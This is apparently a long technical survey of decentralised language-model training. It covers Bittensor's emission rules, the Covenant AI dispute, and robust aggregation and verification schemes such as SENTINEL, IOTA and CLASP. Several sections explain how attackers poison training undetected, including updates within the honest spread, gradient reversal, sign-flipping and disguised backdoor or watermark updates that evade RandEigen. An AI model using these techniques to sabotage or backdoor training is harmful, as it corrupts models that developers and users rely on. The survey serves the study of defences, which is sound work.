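2. The blockchain reduces this share by the proportion of contributors' pay that the subnet withheld in the last period. A subnet withholds pay by directing it to its owner's accounts, where the blockchain burns or recycles it.
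3. A further adjustment multiplies each share by 1 / (1 + (θ / share)³), where θ is normally the 32nd-highest share. The blockchain then rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent.

If θ is 0.8 per cent, a subnet with a share of 0.8 per cent keeps half of it, one with 1.6 per cent keeps 89 per cent, and one with 0.4 per cent keeps 11 per cent. An owner who split a 1.6 per cent subnet into two equal ones would lose about 44 per cent of its emissions, measured before the rescaling. The rule therefore discourages splitting, much as Gauntlet's squared scores do for contributors.

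A subnet's owner can still try to raise the subnet's share by buying its token. The blockchain makes this harder by averaging prices over time, especially slowly for new subnets, and by ignoring any part of a price above 1 TAO. These measures work against a brief surge but not against a rich owner who keeps the price high for months. The price also reflects what traders expect from a subnet, which may have little to do with whether its contributors are training a good model.

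The December 2025 halving affected pay indirectly. It halved the TAO entering the pools, but each subnet issues alpha to its participants on a separate schedule. Contributors could receive as many alpha tokens as before, with less new TAO supporting their price. They pay for chips and electricity in ordinary money, so they depend on that price. Fortune (2025) put the total value of TAO at $2.7 billion around the time of the halving and said the network's promise depended on the price holding up.

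### Covenant AI's exit

On 9 April 2026, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused the network's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of controlling a supposedly decentralised network and of using that control against Covenant AI. Steeves answered the next day, as reported in The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026):

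| Dare's accusation | Steeves's answer |
|---|---|
| Steeves suspended emissions to Covenant AI's subnets. | He cannot suspend emissions. He sold some of the subnets' tokens because the subnets were not running and were burning nearly all of their contributors' pay. |
| He took away the team's power to moderate its community channels. | He temporarily stopped Dare from deleting honest criticism, and never removed his role as moderator. |
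| He deprecated the team's infrastructure without agreement. | He was not sure what this meant. |
| He timed large, visible token sales to put pressure on the team. | The sales were less than 1 per cent of what he had invested in Dare's teams. |

Some of these accounts are compatible. When emissions follow capital flows, a large holder can reduce a subnet's emissions by selling the subnet's token. Steeves said that his sales worked like anyone else's, but few holders have as much to sell. Even a sale of a small part of his total investment could be large compared with a subnet's usual flows. Under the newer rules, a subnet that burned nearly all of its contributors' pay would normally lose most of its emissions without anyone having to sell.

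The current rules also allow a subnet's emissions to be switched off. That does not establish that Steeves could switch them off himself, or that anyone did so against Covenant AI. Blockchain records could help settle the claims about emissions and sales.

Dare's broader accusation is harder to check. Three people hold the keys that authorise upgrades to the network, and Dare said that Steeves effectively controlled all three and made changes whenever he chose. Steeves did not address this claim in his reply. BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* noted at the time that nobody had independently confirmed Covenant AI's accusations. If Dare is right, one person could change the rules that determine contributors' pay, and no scoring rule can remove that risk.

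Covenant AI also faced accusations. TAO Daily stated as fact that the company "dumped $10 million on the community" when it left. CryptoPotato's *Bittensor (TAO) Collapses 20% Daily* attributes the claim that it sold 37,000 TAO to a user of the social network X, so the sale is an allegation rather than a documented fact. The price of TAO did fall, from $338 to $285 within two hours of the announcement, according to The Block.

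Steeves responded to the exit by proposing that a subnet's ownership depend on how long its team commits to keeping its tokens locked. Investors could then see in advance that an owner was preparing to sell. Covenant AI said it would soon announce new projects.

### Subnet 3 after Covenant AI

Within four days of the exit, Steeves had rebuilt subnet 3 under the name Teutonic. Teutonic runs a contest for the best complete model instead of averaging updates. According to its model card, contributors download the current winner, train it however they like and submit the result as a challenger. The first contest ran from 2 June to 10 August 2026 and produced Teutonic-I, which has 8.6 billion parameters but which the team markets as having 10 billion.

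The new rules change what counts as copying, because everyone is supposed to start from the winner's model. But an unchanged copy cannot win. The evaluator measures the losses of the challenger's and the winner's models on the same texts and estimates how much of the average difference could be due to chance. The challenger wins only if a cautious estimate of its average reduction in loss exceeds 0.0015.

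An exact copy has an advantage of zero. Someone could add random noise to many copies and hope for a lucky result, but the test's significance level is 0.001, so a challenger with no real advantage should win fewer than one duel in a thousand. A contributor also can't prepare for particular test texts, because the evaluator selects them using the hash of the block that contains the submission.

These protections reject small but real improvements, and they waste work. Challengers won only 203 of 2,163 duels. The training behind the other 1,960 submissions did not directly enter the winning model, although Gauntlet might have averaged some of the useful parts. Winning duels also did not reliably produce a better model. The team released the 191st winner, which it still considered the best after twelve more challengers had won.

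A contest like this may also be easy for weight copiers. A new winner emerged about every eight hours on average. If validators gave the whole score to the current winner, a copier using 72-minute-old scores would still identify that winner about 87 per cent of the time.

Teutonic-I's reported results are good for its size. It scored 75.3 on MMLU, compared with 67.1 for Covenant-72B, which has more than eight times as many parameters. Covenant-72B did slightly better on HellaSwag. Nobody has independently reproduced these scores, and the model card does not identify the 12 datasets behind the evaluation. Contributors chose their own training data, so some may have trained on the benchmark questions, deliberately or by accident. The team has not published a check for this.

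Steeves, the first author of the project's technical report, had promised to train a model with about 30 billion parameters in a month. The first contest took 70 days to produce a much smaller one. For its next model, Teutonic has published a randomly initialized starting point with 110 billion parameters, of which about 7.3 billion are active for any one token.

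## Combining updates when some are malicious

When a harmful update gets past a validator, the damage it does depends on how the network combines it with the others.

If four honest contributors propose changes of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0 to a parameter and an attacker sends −50, the plain average is −9.2. The median, which is the middle value when the five are sorted, is 1.0, and it would stay 1.0 however large a negative number the attacker sent.

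### Five robust rules

Researchers call a rule that limits the influence of extreme updates a robust aggregation rule. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, compared four established rules with one of their own, centered clipping:

- The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the contributors' values separately for every parameter.
- The trimmed mean discards an equal number of the highest and lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest.
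- The geometric median treats each update as a point in space and finds the point with the smallest total distance to all of them.
- Krum adopts one contributor's entire update. If at most f of the n contributors are malicious, it adds up each update's squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and selects the update with the smallest sum. It needs n to be at least 2f + 3.
- Centered clipping starts from an estimate v, normally the previous round's result, and limits how far each contributor can pull it.

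The formula for centered clipping is

new v = v + (1/n) × sum of (xᵢ − v) × min(1, τ / ‖xᵢ − v‖)

Here xᵢ is a contributor's update and τ is the longest pull allowed. If v is 0.9 and τ is 0.2 in the example above, the attacker's pull shrinks from −50.9 to −0.2, and the result is 0.94.

| Rule | Result in the example | Attackers tolerated among 20 | Work in each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.00 | 9 | Sort 20 values for every parameter |
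| Trimmed mean | 0.97 | As many as it trims at each end, up to 9 | Sort 20 values for every parameter |
| Geometric median | 1.00 | 9 | Several passes over all updates |
| Krum | 1.00 | 8 | Compare all 190 pairs |
| Centered clipping | 0.94 | 2 according to the proof, more in tests | Often a single pass |

"Tolerated" means only that the attackers cannot push the result arbitrarily far. They can still push it some of the way.

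In a network the size of Covenant-72B, comparing all 190 pairs among 20 updates would take roughly 40 trillion calculations, about a hundred-thousandth of what one contributor does in a round of training. Memory is a bigger problem, because the 20 updates, with 72 billion parameters each, take up 5.8 terabytes at four bytes per parameter. The compressed files total only about 40 gigabytes, but compression interferes with several of these rules.

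### Damage without an attacker

Robust rules can also harm training when everyone is honest, because they may discard rare but useful updates as outliers. Karimireddy and colleagues trained classifiers on images of handwritten digits in which each digit was half as common as the one before. Those trained with the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median or Krum learned only the two most common digits and reached about 75 per cent accuracy, equal to those digits' share of the data. The trimmed mean and centered clipping did not have this problem.

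Text is similarly uneven, with a few common subjects and many rare ones. But each machine in this test calculated its update from a single image, while a contributor to Covenant-72B processed about 12 million tokens per round. The contributor's update therefore already mixed common and rare material, so the loss should be much smaller.

### Attacks within the honest spread

In 2019, two research groups showed that attackers can defeat robust rules without sending extreme values. In Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg's "A Little Is Enough" attack, the attackers agree on a value that differs from the honest average but lies within the normal spread of honest updates.

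Suppose six honest contributors send 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.4, which average 1.0, and three attackers all send 0.7. The median of the nine values is 0.8, and so is the trimmed mean if it discards three values at each end. Krum does worst, selecting 0.7 because the three identical values are each other's nearest neighbours. The attackers' value does not look suspicious, since an honest contributor sent 0.6, but the model moves too little in every round.

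Xie, Koyejo and Gupta's attack, inner-product manipulation, can reverse the direction of training. The attackers calculate the average of the honest updates and send a small negative multiple of it. This works best when honest contributors disagree so much that their average is close to zero. For example, if six honest contributors send −0.9, −0.3, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, their average is 0.1. If three attackers multiply that by −0.6 and each send −0.06, the median of all nine values is −0.06, while the plain average is about 0.05 and still has the right sign. Using the median can therefore be worse than plain averaging when attackers know that the network uses it.

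Both attacks require some knowledge of the honest updates, which attackers under Gauntlet would have to download before the upload window closes.

### Using each contributor's history

These attacks succeed because honest updates are noisy. The noise changes from round to round, but the attackers keep pushing in the same direction. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that a rule that ignores past rounds can leave an error that remains however long training lasts.

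Their remedy is for each contributor to send a running average of its gradients, known as momentum:

new m = (1 − β) × current gradient + β × old m

With β at 0.9, momentum shrinks independent noise to about 23 per cent of its original size. In the first example, the honest values have a standard deviation of about 0.26, so the attackers' 0.7 is little more than one standard deviation below the average. With momentum, the standard deviation falls to 0.06, which puts 0.7 almost five standard deviations below the average. To stay hidden, the attackers have to keep their values about four times closer to the average.

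Karimireddy and colleagues tested this on an image classifier trained by 25 machines. Five of the machines were malicious, or 11 in the tests of inner-product manipulation. Momentum generally improved all the robust rules. Centered clipping performed best in almost every test, and against both of the 2019 attacks it did nearly as well as training without attackers.

An account's history is useful only if the same party has controlled the account throughout. The proof assumes that the same participants are malicious in every round. If attackers can change places with honest participants between rounds, the permanent error affects every rule, with or without momentum. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance, perhaps with identification, but a permissionless network does not do this.

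### Two limits

No rule that uses only the updates can guarantee success once half of the contributors are malicious. If ten contributors send 1.0 and ten send −1.0, the rule has no way to tell which ten are honest. With 11 attackers, a robust rule would treat the honest contributors as the outliers, and Karimireddy and colleagues show that the error can then be unlimited. An attacker who can afford to rent a majority is therefore very dangerous. A validator that repeats the training or measures the loss on its own data can avoid this limit, because it has evidence besides the updates.

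The other limit applies even when there are few attackers. Suppose 18 contributors send 1.0 and two send 10. The right answer is the average, 1.9, if all 20 are honest and the two have unusual data, but it is 1.0 if the two are attackers. The network receives the same numbers in both cases, so any rule must be wrong by at least 0.45 in one of them.

Momentum does not help when honest contributors have different data, because those differences persist from round to round just as an attack does. Adding contributors does not help either if the proportions stay the same. According to *Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks* (2025), most leading robust rules can guarantee only that their error stays within a bound set by the largest deviation among honest updates. Networks that give everyone random samples of the same text, as Gauntlet does, keep this deviation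 small. A network that recruited hospitals or law firms for their private documents would have much more trouble distinguishing honest contributors with specialized data from malicious ones.

### A design for open collaborations

Robust averaging limits the damage in each step, but a patient attacker can do a little damage in every step. Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, therefore combined centered clipping with random checks and bans. Their system has no central server, and it works as follows:

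1. A public random number determines which data each participant uses. Everyone calculates a gradient on the assigned data and publishes hashes of it.
2. The participants share the work of averaging. With 16 of them, each gradient has 16 parts. The first participant collects everyone's first part, combines them by centered clipping and returns the result, the second does the same with the second parts, and so on.
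3. The participants jointly draw a new random number that none of them can predict or control. Each uses it to calculate one check number for every combined part and publishes these numbers. If whoever combined a part did so correctly, the check numbers for that part add up to zero.
4. The random number also selects a few participants as validators. They spend the next step repeating other participants' calculations instead of their own. If a validator reports an error, everyone repeats the disputed calculation, and the network bans either the accused or the false accuser.

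Some disputes leave no evidence. For example, if one participant says that another never sent its data, nobody else can tell who is lying. Gorbunov and colleagues let any participant remove another, but the participant who does so is removed too. An attacker can therefore abuse this rule to remove only one honest participant. If seven of 16 participants are malicious and one of them does this, the malicious share falls from 44 to 43 per cent.

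The additional messages are hashes and single numbers, so their size does not grow with the model. In a test on a language model, the clipping added less than 3 per cent to the time per step, and less than 4 per cent during an attack. The checks take more computation, since two validators among 16 participants use an eighth of the network's capacity.

In the main experiment, 16 machines trained an image classifier, and seven of them began to attack after 1,000 steps. The attacks included reversed gradients multiplied by 1,000, wrong labels and both of the 2019 attacks. With strong clipping and one validator per step, training recovered from every attack except "A Little Is Enough", which required two validators. The network usually banned all seven attackers within 150 steps. The robust rules that Gorbunov and colleagues tested for comparison failed against most of the attacks, and the coordinate-wise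 median could not train the model even without an attacker.

They also trained ALBERT-large, a compact language model. With 64 machines, 31 of them malicious, the network banned every attacker within 100 to 150 steps, and the loss returned to its normal course after about 150 steps. This is impressive with almost half the machines malicious, but it comes from a single run for each of two attacks, random directions and reversed gradients. They did not try the two 2019 attacks on the language model because those would have required an extra exchange of data at every step.

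### Making newcomers wait

In an open network, a banned attacker can return under a new name. Gorbunov and colleagues therefore put newcomers on probation, during which they calculate gradients that the network checks but does not use. A newcomer becomes a full participant only after randomly chosen validators have approved its work T times. A single missing or wrong result leads to a ban, during probation or after it. The number of newcomers on probation cannot exceed half the number of full participants.

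This rule makes it unprofitable to spread one machine over several accounts. Suppose an attacker splits a machine's time equally between two accounts, and each account sends made-up hashes while the machine is working for the other. If T is 10, each account has a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving, so the attacker keeps about 0.002 accounts on average, compared with one if it had used the machine honestly.

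Gorbunov and colleagues present the waiting period as a heuristic without a full proof. It works only if attackers have less than half of the network's computing power, with a small safety margin because malicious validators can approve one another without doing the work. Honest newcomers must also work before their updates count. A network that pays contributors would have to decide whether to pay them during this period, and doing so would let returning attackers recover part of what they spent to rejoin.

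The design would be hard to use unchanged in a network like Covenant-72B. It compares hashes, so honest machines must produce identical numbers, and the machines in the language-model test all had the same type of GPU. It also requires contributors to follow a fixed training recipe. Its participants exchange gradients after every step, whereas a validator in Covenant-72B would have had to repeat 30 training steps on a 72-billion-parameter model to check one update.

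### What live networks do instead

Lidin and colleagues considered more sophisticated robust rules for Gauntlet but objected that many add considerable overhead or slow training. They instead scaled updates to equal length and kept only the signs of the average. In simulations without attackers, the scaling did not slow training. For Covenant-72B, they kept the scaling but dropped the sign step.

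If all updates have the same length, one of 20 contributors can move the average by only about a twentieth of that length. But attackers can still choose a direction and all push that way, and their influence then depends on how well the honest contributors agree.

Suppose all updates have a length of 1 and the attackers push directly against whatever the honest updates have in common. If the honest updates are identical, the attackers need half of the 20 places to stop progress. If the honest updates have a similarity of only 0.1, about a third of each one's length points in the shared direction and the rest is noise. Five attackers are then enough to reverse the training:

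| Attackers among 20 | Progress if honest updates are identical | Progress if their similarity is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 90% | 79% |
| 3 | 70% | 38% |
| 5 | 50% | −4% |

Averaging updates of equal length may therefore fail even when far fewer than half of the contributors are malicious. The malicious share that causes failure depends on how similar honest updates are in a real run, which validators could measure from the files they already download.

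An attacker can also concentrate its update on a few parameters. For the same overall length, an update that changes a thousandth as many parameters can change each one by about 32 times as much.

Taking signs limits how far any parameter can move in a round, but it also makes small attacks more effective. If 19 honest values for a parameter add up to 0.3 and the attacker sends −0.4, the total is −0.1. An ordinary average would barely move the parameter, but taking the sign moves it by the full learning rate in the wrong direction. An attacker who finds the parameters on which honest contributors are almost evenly divided can therefore reverse many of their updates with small values.

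### Compressed, infrequent updates

Most of the classic rules assume that contributors send complete gradients after every step. In Covenant-72B, contributors sent an update after 30 steps and included only 64 of every 4,096 values. If each of 20 contributors had chosen its values independently, 73 per cent of the parameters would have received no value and another 23 per cent would have received only one. A coordinate-wise median counts missing values as zeros, so the combined update would be zero almost everywhere. Honest contributors probably choose many of the same parameters, but the median would change a parameter only if about half of them chose it.

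In *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (2025), the server avoids this problem by telling all contributors which parameters to send, and then applies a trimmed mean. But contributors can then no longer choose their largest values, and that choice is what makes the compression in Covenant-72B so efficient. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026) combines compression and robust averaging with double momentum.

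Training for 30 steps between updates averages out some of the noise, much as momentum does, which leaves attackers less noise to hide in. But a harmful update that gets through replaces 30 steps of honest work, and the network collects evidence about each contributor more slowly. At Covenant-72B's pace, ten rounds of history took about three and a half hours to collect.

Recent tests of the simple rules do not always show how well they would work for language models. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression* (2026) found that the median and the trimmed mean kept the error bounded when 10 or 20 per cent of machines were malicious, although the result was further from that of a central calculation on all the data. The model tested was a small statistical classifier, far simpler than a language model.

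Researchers disagree about whether stronger guarantees can hold for models with billions of parameters. The strongest rules look for coordinated shifts that can't be detected in any single parameter. If attackers shift each of 10,000 parameters by a tenth of the honest standard deviation, each shift looks normal. But if the honest noise is independent across parameters, the combined shift is ten standard deviations along the attackers' common direction. A rule that finds this direction can remove the attackers' updates.

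*Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (Huang, Shao and Baluta, 2026) argues that most of these rules cannot achieve their proven guarantees in a large language model, because the search they require takes too much computation. The paper exempts RandEigen, which compares the updates in smaller, randomly chosen spaces. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) also claims strong guarantees, with a running time that grows only slightly faster than the amount of data.

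In a network with 20 contributors, the updates provide very little information about what is normal across billions of parameters. This may be a more serious obstacle than computation, since the direction of greatest spread can be worked out from the 190 pairwise comparisons between updates. Luo and colleagues still count trust among the open problems of training language models across institutions.

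Huang and colleagues' experiments show how an attacker might get past even RandEigen. They fine-tuned language models on watermarked text, which contains a hidden statistical pattern that lets its owner detect whether someone has trained a model on it. In their scenario, the server is the adversary and uses robust averaging to remove the watermark. Several existing watermarks survived plain averaging and two older strong rules, but not RandEigen.

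They then adjusted the watermarked updates to resemble honest ones while still pushing the model in the same direction every round. The watermark now survived RandEigen. When 3.3 per cent of the data carried it, the probability of a signal that strong arising by chance was about 2 per cent. When 13.3 per cent did, the probability was about 1 in 20 billion. The participants in this study were protecting their data, but a saboteur or someone planting a backdoor could disguise harmful updates the same way.

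## When each contributor holds only part of the model

Robust averaging compares complete updates, so each contributor needs enough memory for the whole model. In pipeline training, each contributor holds only one stage (a few consecutive layers), which often fits on a single consumer GPU. But one stage cannot produce a complete update, so a validator cannot directly measure how a contributor's work affects the loss.

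### How an error spreads

The first stage turns a text into activations and sends them to the second, which processes them and sends its own activations to the next. The last stage calculates the loss. Gradients then pass back through the stages in reverse order, so each stage can compute the updates to its own parameters.

Suppose three stages each multiply their input by a single parameter, and the parameters are 2, 3 and 0.5. An input of 1 produces activations of 2 and 6 and a final output of 3. If the right answer is 4 and the loss is the squared error, the gradients for the three parameters are −3, −2 and −12. If the first contributor sends 0 instead of 2, every later activation becomes 0. The gradients for the second and third parameters also become 0, so those stages learn nothing even though the two honest contributors running them did their work correctly.

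A false gradient does less damage than a false activation because it affects only earlier stages. If the second contributor sends back 3 instead of −3, the first stage moves its parameter the wrong way, but the other two train as usual. Dolatabadi and colleagues add that activations are orders of magnitude larger than the gradients stages exchange, which gives an attacker more room to disrupt the activations.

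Contributors in the same stage hold copies of the same parameters and average them from time to time. A robust rule such as Krum can protect this averaging but not the activations, because each contributor's activations come from a different text and averaging them would make no sense. *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* (2023) concluded that defences from federated learning cannot be applied directly to pipelines.

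### Doing every stage twice

The published version of that work, by Lu, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, proposes a training framework with a "100% detection strategy". Dolatabadi and colleagues describe this as having a second contributor repeat the calculation of each contributor who trains. With 320 contributors, 160 would train and 160 would check their work.

This catches subtle errors as well as obvious ones, but it halves the network's speed. Like refereed delegation, it also fails when one party owns both members of a pair.

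### SENTINEL

Dolatabadi and colleagues at Pluralis Research developed SENTINEL to avoid this repetition. The operator places trusted computers, called verifiers, between the stages, and all activations and gradients pass through them. The verifiers check whether these signals look normal, not whether they are correct. They do not run the model, so they need no GPU.

For each stage, the verifier keeps a running average of the signals:

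new average = β × old average + (1 − β) × mean of the current signals

Here β is 0.9 for activations and 0.8 for gradients. The verifier then measures how far each contributor's signal lies from the average in four ways:

- The mean absolute difference is the average gap between matching entries.
- The normalised Euclidean distance rescales both signals to the same mean and spread before comparing them, so it responds to their pattern and not their size.
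- The sign flip ratio is the share of entries with opposite signs.
- The sliced Wasserstein distance uses random projections to estimate how far one distribution of values would have to shift to match the other.

Normal distances change as the model learns, so the verifier sets its limits from the previous 100 steps. It finds the values q₁, q₂ and q₃ below which a quarter, half and three quarters of the recent distances lie. It flags a new distance d if

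|d − q₂| ≥ k × (q₃ − q₁)

Suppose the three values are 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14. With k at its conventional value of 1.5, the margin is 0.06, so the verifier flags a distance of 0.18 or more. By this formula it also flags a distance of 0.06 or less, which could catch a contributor who sends an estimate of the average without doing the work. The verifier adjusts k to keep false alarms near a chosen rate, such as 1 per cent.

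One false activation can also make honest contributors' signals in later stages look abnormal. When a verifier flags a signal, it notifies the later verifiers, which stop updating their statistics for that batch and do not attribute the anomaly to the contributors who process it. In the backward pass, the verifiers send the stored average gradient in place of the real one, so training continues and the attacker sees no sign of having been caught.

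A signal more than 100 times the limit triggers an immediate ban. A smaller violation adds one to a counter, and a contributor whose count reaches five is banned. The count falls by one after 100 clean steps in a row, so a brief fault does not exclude an honest contributor. An attacker who exceeded the limit only once every 101 steps would never reach five, although the verifiers would still replace the affected gradients.

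### What SENTINEL catches

In the main tests, 128 contributors, arranged in 16 stages of eight, trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. A quarter of the contributors in a stage were malicious, and a quarter of those attacked at any one time. Training lasted 5,000 steps, and the attacks began after the first 1,000.

Dolatabadi and colleagues report an F1 score for each attack. It combines precision, the share of flagged contributors who were malicious, with recall, the share of malicious contributors whom SENTINEL flagged:

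F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score is high only if both are high. Without any attack, the final loss was 3.82.

| Attack | Loss without SENTINEL | Loss with SENTINEL | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations all zero | 11.76 | 3.81 | 100% |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 7.68 | 3.84 | 94% |
| Random noise added to activations | 3.89 | 3.83 | 88% |
| Gradients all one | 10.63 | 3.82 | 94% |
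| Gradients replaced with subtle noise | 4.18 | 3.94 | 88% |
| Gradients reversed | 3.89 | 3.89 | 0% |
| 1% of gradient signs flipped | 3.98 | 3.99 | 0% |

A loss of 11.76 is about what a model would score by guessing at random among the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary. SENTINEL prevented this collapse, banning the attackers after an average of 6.5 steps.

It never detected reversed gradients or randomly flipped gradient signs. These attacks raised the final loss by 0.07 to 0.17, which is an increase in perplexity of about 8 to 19 per cent. They probably escaped detection because gradients for different texts point in different directions, so their running average is close to zero, and a reversed gradient is about as far from that average as the correct one.

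Dolatabadi and colleagues prove, under simplified conditions, that attackers who stay below a fixed limit can push the final model only a bounded distance from where it would otherwise settle. The distance grows in proportion to the limit. This is a useful guarantee against collapse, but a saboteur may only want to make the model slightly worse, and a loss of 0.17 is large for a run that is supposed to compete with centralised training.

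Combining the four measures mattered when attackers used a mixture of methods. With three of every eight contributors malicious, the loss was 3.83 with all four measures and 10.27 with the normalised Euclidean distance alone, though the mean absolute difference alone did nearly as well, at 3.88. The memory of past steps also mattered. In a test with delayed activations, comparing signals only with the current average gave a precision of 23 per cent and a loss of 6.25.

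In the mixed test, SENTINEL caught 92 per cent of the attackers, but 16 per cent of the contributors it flagged were honest. On a 1.2-billion-parameter model, it caught everyone who sent delayed activations, but more than 60 per cent of those it flagged were honest. Training can survive losing the honest contributors, but the error rate is far too high for slashing the stakes of flagged contributors.

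In the largest test of SENTINEL, 176 contributors trained a 4-billion-parameter model. Precision was 94.9 per cent and recall 68.6 per cent (F1 score 79.6 per cent). At those rates, it would catch about 69 of every 100 attackers and wrongly flag about four honest contributors. The final loss was 3.714, compared with 3.668 without an attack, so most of the attackers SENTINEL missed probably did little harm.

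### What the operator has to provide

SENTINEL needs an operator whom everyone trusts to run the verifiers. Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate that a verifier costs $0.154 an hour and a contributor's machine costs $1.212. At those prices, 32 verifiers would add about $5 an hour to the $155 cost of a network with 128 contributors. Duplicating the work instead, while keeping the same speed, would add another $155 an hour.

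The operator must also keep attackers out of the first and last stages, which handle the text and calculate the loss, and out of the whole pipeline during the warm-up. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that operators commonly begin training on their own machines anyway. In their example, an operator trains a 40-layer model on 40 machines and then admits 280 public ones, so it owns 12.5 per cent of the network. The operator needs one reliable copy of every stage regardless, because volunteers may leave. This arrangement is reasonable for a company that wants extra computation, but it rules out a group of strangers who could together train a model that none of them could hold alone.

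SENTINEL requires that fewer than half of the contributors in each stage be malicious. Random assignment makes this likely only when stages are large or attackers are few. Attackers are also harder to distinguish from honest contributors when they coordinate. SENTINEL stayed effective when up to 60 per cent of the attackers acted at the same time, but above that it flagged many more honest contributors.

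Dolatabadi and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how SENTINEL worked, kept their own running average and pushed their signals steadily away from it. SENTINEL caught them all, but this attack was severe enough to raise the loss to 7.78 without verification. A more careful attacker could start from the gradient attacks that SENTINEL already misses. A normal-looking signal also doesn't rule out a backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* describes an attacker who plants hidden behaviour from a single intermediate stage.

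### Pluralis's open runs

Pluralis Research has trained three models in public pipelines. Its *What is Agora?* dates the first, Node0-7.5B, to September 2025 and reports that it was trained on 36.6 billion tokens. More than 1,700 consumer GPUs took part, according to Pluralis Research's *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*. Pluralis-8B, the 40-day run with 330 contributor machines, followed in May 2026 and was trained on 531.8 billion tokens. Pluralis-13B, in September 2026, was a shorter test of a new architecture, trained on 62.4 billion tokens.

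The 8B run shows that a pipeline can survive constant changes in membership. Avraham and colleagues counted 669 arrivals and 607 departures, and the loss stayed close to that of a centralised run. The run provides much less evidence that a pipeline can withstand attackers. In May 2026, Pluralis Research's *Overview* of Agora listed defence against peers who want to disrupt training as future work, "not yet implemented".

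The operator instead relied mainly on screening contributors before admitting them and on keeping the most sensitive jobs for itself. A contributor's software also shut itself down if it found invalid numbers in its gradients or failed two of its last three averaging rounds. These shutdown rules remove broken machines, but an attacker who managed to run altered software could delete them. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the operator cannot connect to a contributor's machine to confirm that it is doing its work.

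SENTINEL has since become harder to add. In the 8B run, coordinating computers called trainers carried every signal from one stage to the next, and Dolatabadi and colleagues had proposed turning such trainers into verifiers. They tested this on 128 rented cloud machines, where training broke down without verification and continued normally with it. But the upgraded design in Pluralis Research's *Training Architecture* has no trainers, and each contributor sends its activations directly to a machine it chooses in the next stage. To add verification, Pluralis would have to bring back trusted relays or let contributors check one another, and some of the contributors doing the checking may be malicious.

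### IOTA

A pipeline on Bittensor needs a way to choose whom to pay as well as whom to exclude. Contributors to subnet 9 used to compete by training complete models, and the winner took all the rewards. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes a replacement in which contributors train one model together. The researchers work at Macrocosmos, the company that developed the new system. A central program, the orchestrator, assigns each contributor a stage of the model and signals when contributors should combine their parameters.

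A validator checks a randomly chosen contributor's work by repeating it for a while, starting from the same parameters and processing the same inputs. It compares the results by cosine similarity, which allows for small numerical differences. Contributors do not know when a validator is checking them. Their pay depends on how many backward passes they complete in the checked period, and each score expires after a fixed time. Because the training recipe is fixed, contributors have no reason to look for better methods.

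Random checks deter lazy contributors better than saboteurs. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that some attacks can ruin a pipeline within a few steps, before a random check is likely to find them.

IOTA also duplicates the averaging of parameters within each stage, which takes far less computation than duplicating the training. It divides the parameters into as many pieces as there are pairs of contributors and gives each pair one piece to average. If the two results differ, at least one contributor is wrong. Fifty contributors form 1,225 pairs, so a party with ten of those accounts would control both copies of 45 pieces, or 3.7 per cent of the parameters.

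Quinque and colleagues argue that contributors cannot collude because each knows only its own assignments. But someone with ten accounts can compare their assignments and see which pieces the accounts share.

### Inferring quality from random paths

CLASP, short for Contribution Loss Assessment via Sampling of Pathways, needs much less computation than repeating the training. The orchestrator sends each text through a randomly chosen contributor in every stage and records the path and the final loss. A validator then averages the losses of all the texts that passed through each contributor. A contributor who corrupts activations will have an unusually high average.

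Suppose two stages have two contributors each. The normal loss is 4.50, and B2 raises it by 10 per cent whenever a text passes through it:

| | Through B1 | Through B2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through A1 | 4.50 | 4.95 | 4.725 |
| Through A2 | 4.50 | 4.95 | 4.725 |
| Average | 4.50 | 4.95 | |

B2 stands out clearly. But B1 also looks better than A1 and A2, although all three are equally honest, because texts that pass through B1 never pass through B2. Quinque and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation with five stages of five contributors and welcomed it because it makes attackers easier to spot. The effect would be a flaw in a payment rule, because a party with two accounts in the same stage could use one to sabotage training and raise the other's relative score.

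Their simulation used the same 10 per cent increase, with random variation of 0.2 in the loss of each batch. They expect real attacks to have a larger effect, but some of the attacks on SENTINEL's test model raised the loss by only 2 per cent, even with many attackers. With the simulation's random variation, a contributor that raised the loss by 0.01 would have to process about 3,600 batches before the effect was three times the random error in its average loss.

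CLASP also depends on contributors in the last stage to calculate and report the loss honestly. Quinque and colleagues suggest spot checks, or having those contributors submit their most likely predictions so that validators can recalculate the loss. They assume that contributors in different stages do not coordinate, which is hard to guarantee when one person can open several accounts.

The plan was to launch IOTA on Bittensor's main network on 2 June 2025 without CLASP, and to add CLASP once the system was stable. The published evidence is preliminary. Apart from simulations, it consists mainly of a compression test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with at most 400 million tokens.

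False gradients are a more basic problem for CLASP, because they leave the loss of the current text unchanged. The damage appears only after earlier stages have updated their parameters, and CLASP would then attribute the higher losses to the contributors who received the false gradients. IOTA's repeated calculations do not have this weakness. A reversed gradient, for example, has a cosine similarity of −1 to the correct one, so a validator watching at the time would catch it immediately.

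## Backdoors and poisoned training data

A contributor who reverses gradients damages the whole model, so the loss eventually rises, even if nobody can tell who caused it. A backdoor can leave the loss almost unchanged. If its trigger appears in one text in a billion and adds 10 to the loss on that text, the average loss rises by 0.00000001, far less than it varies from one batch to the next.

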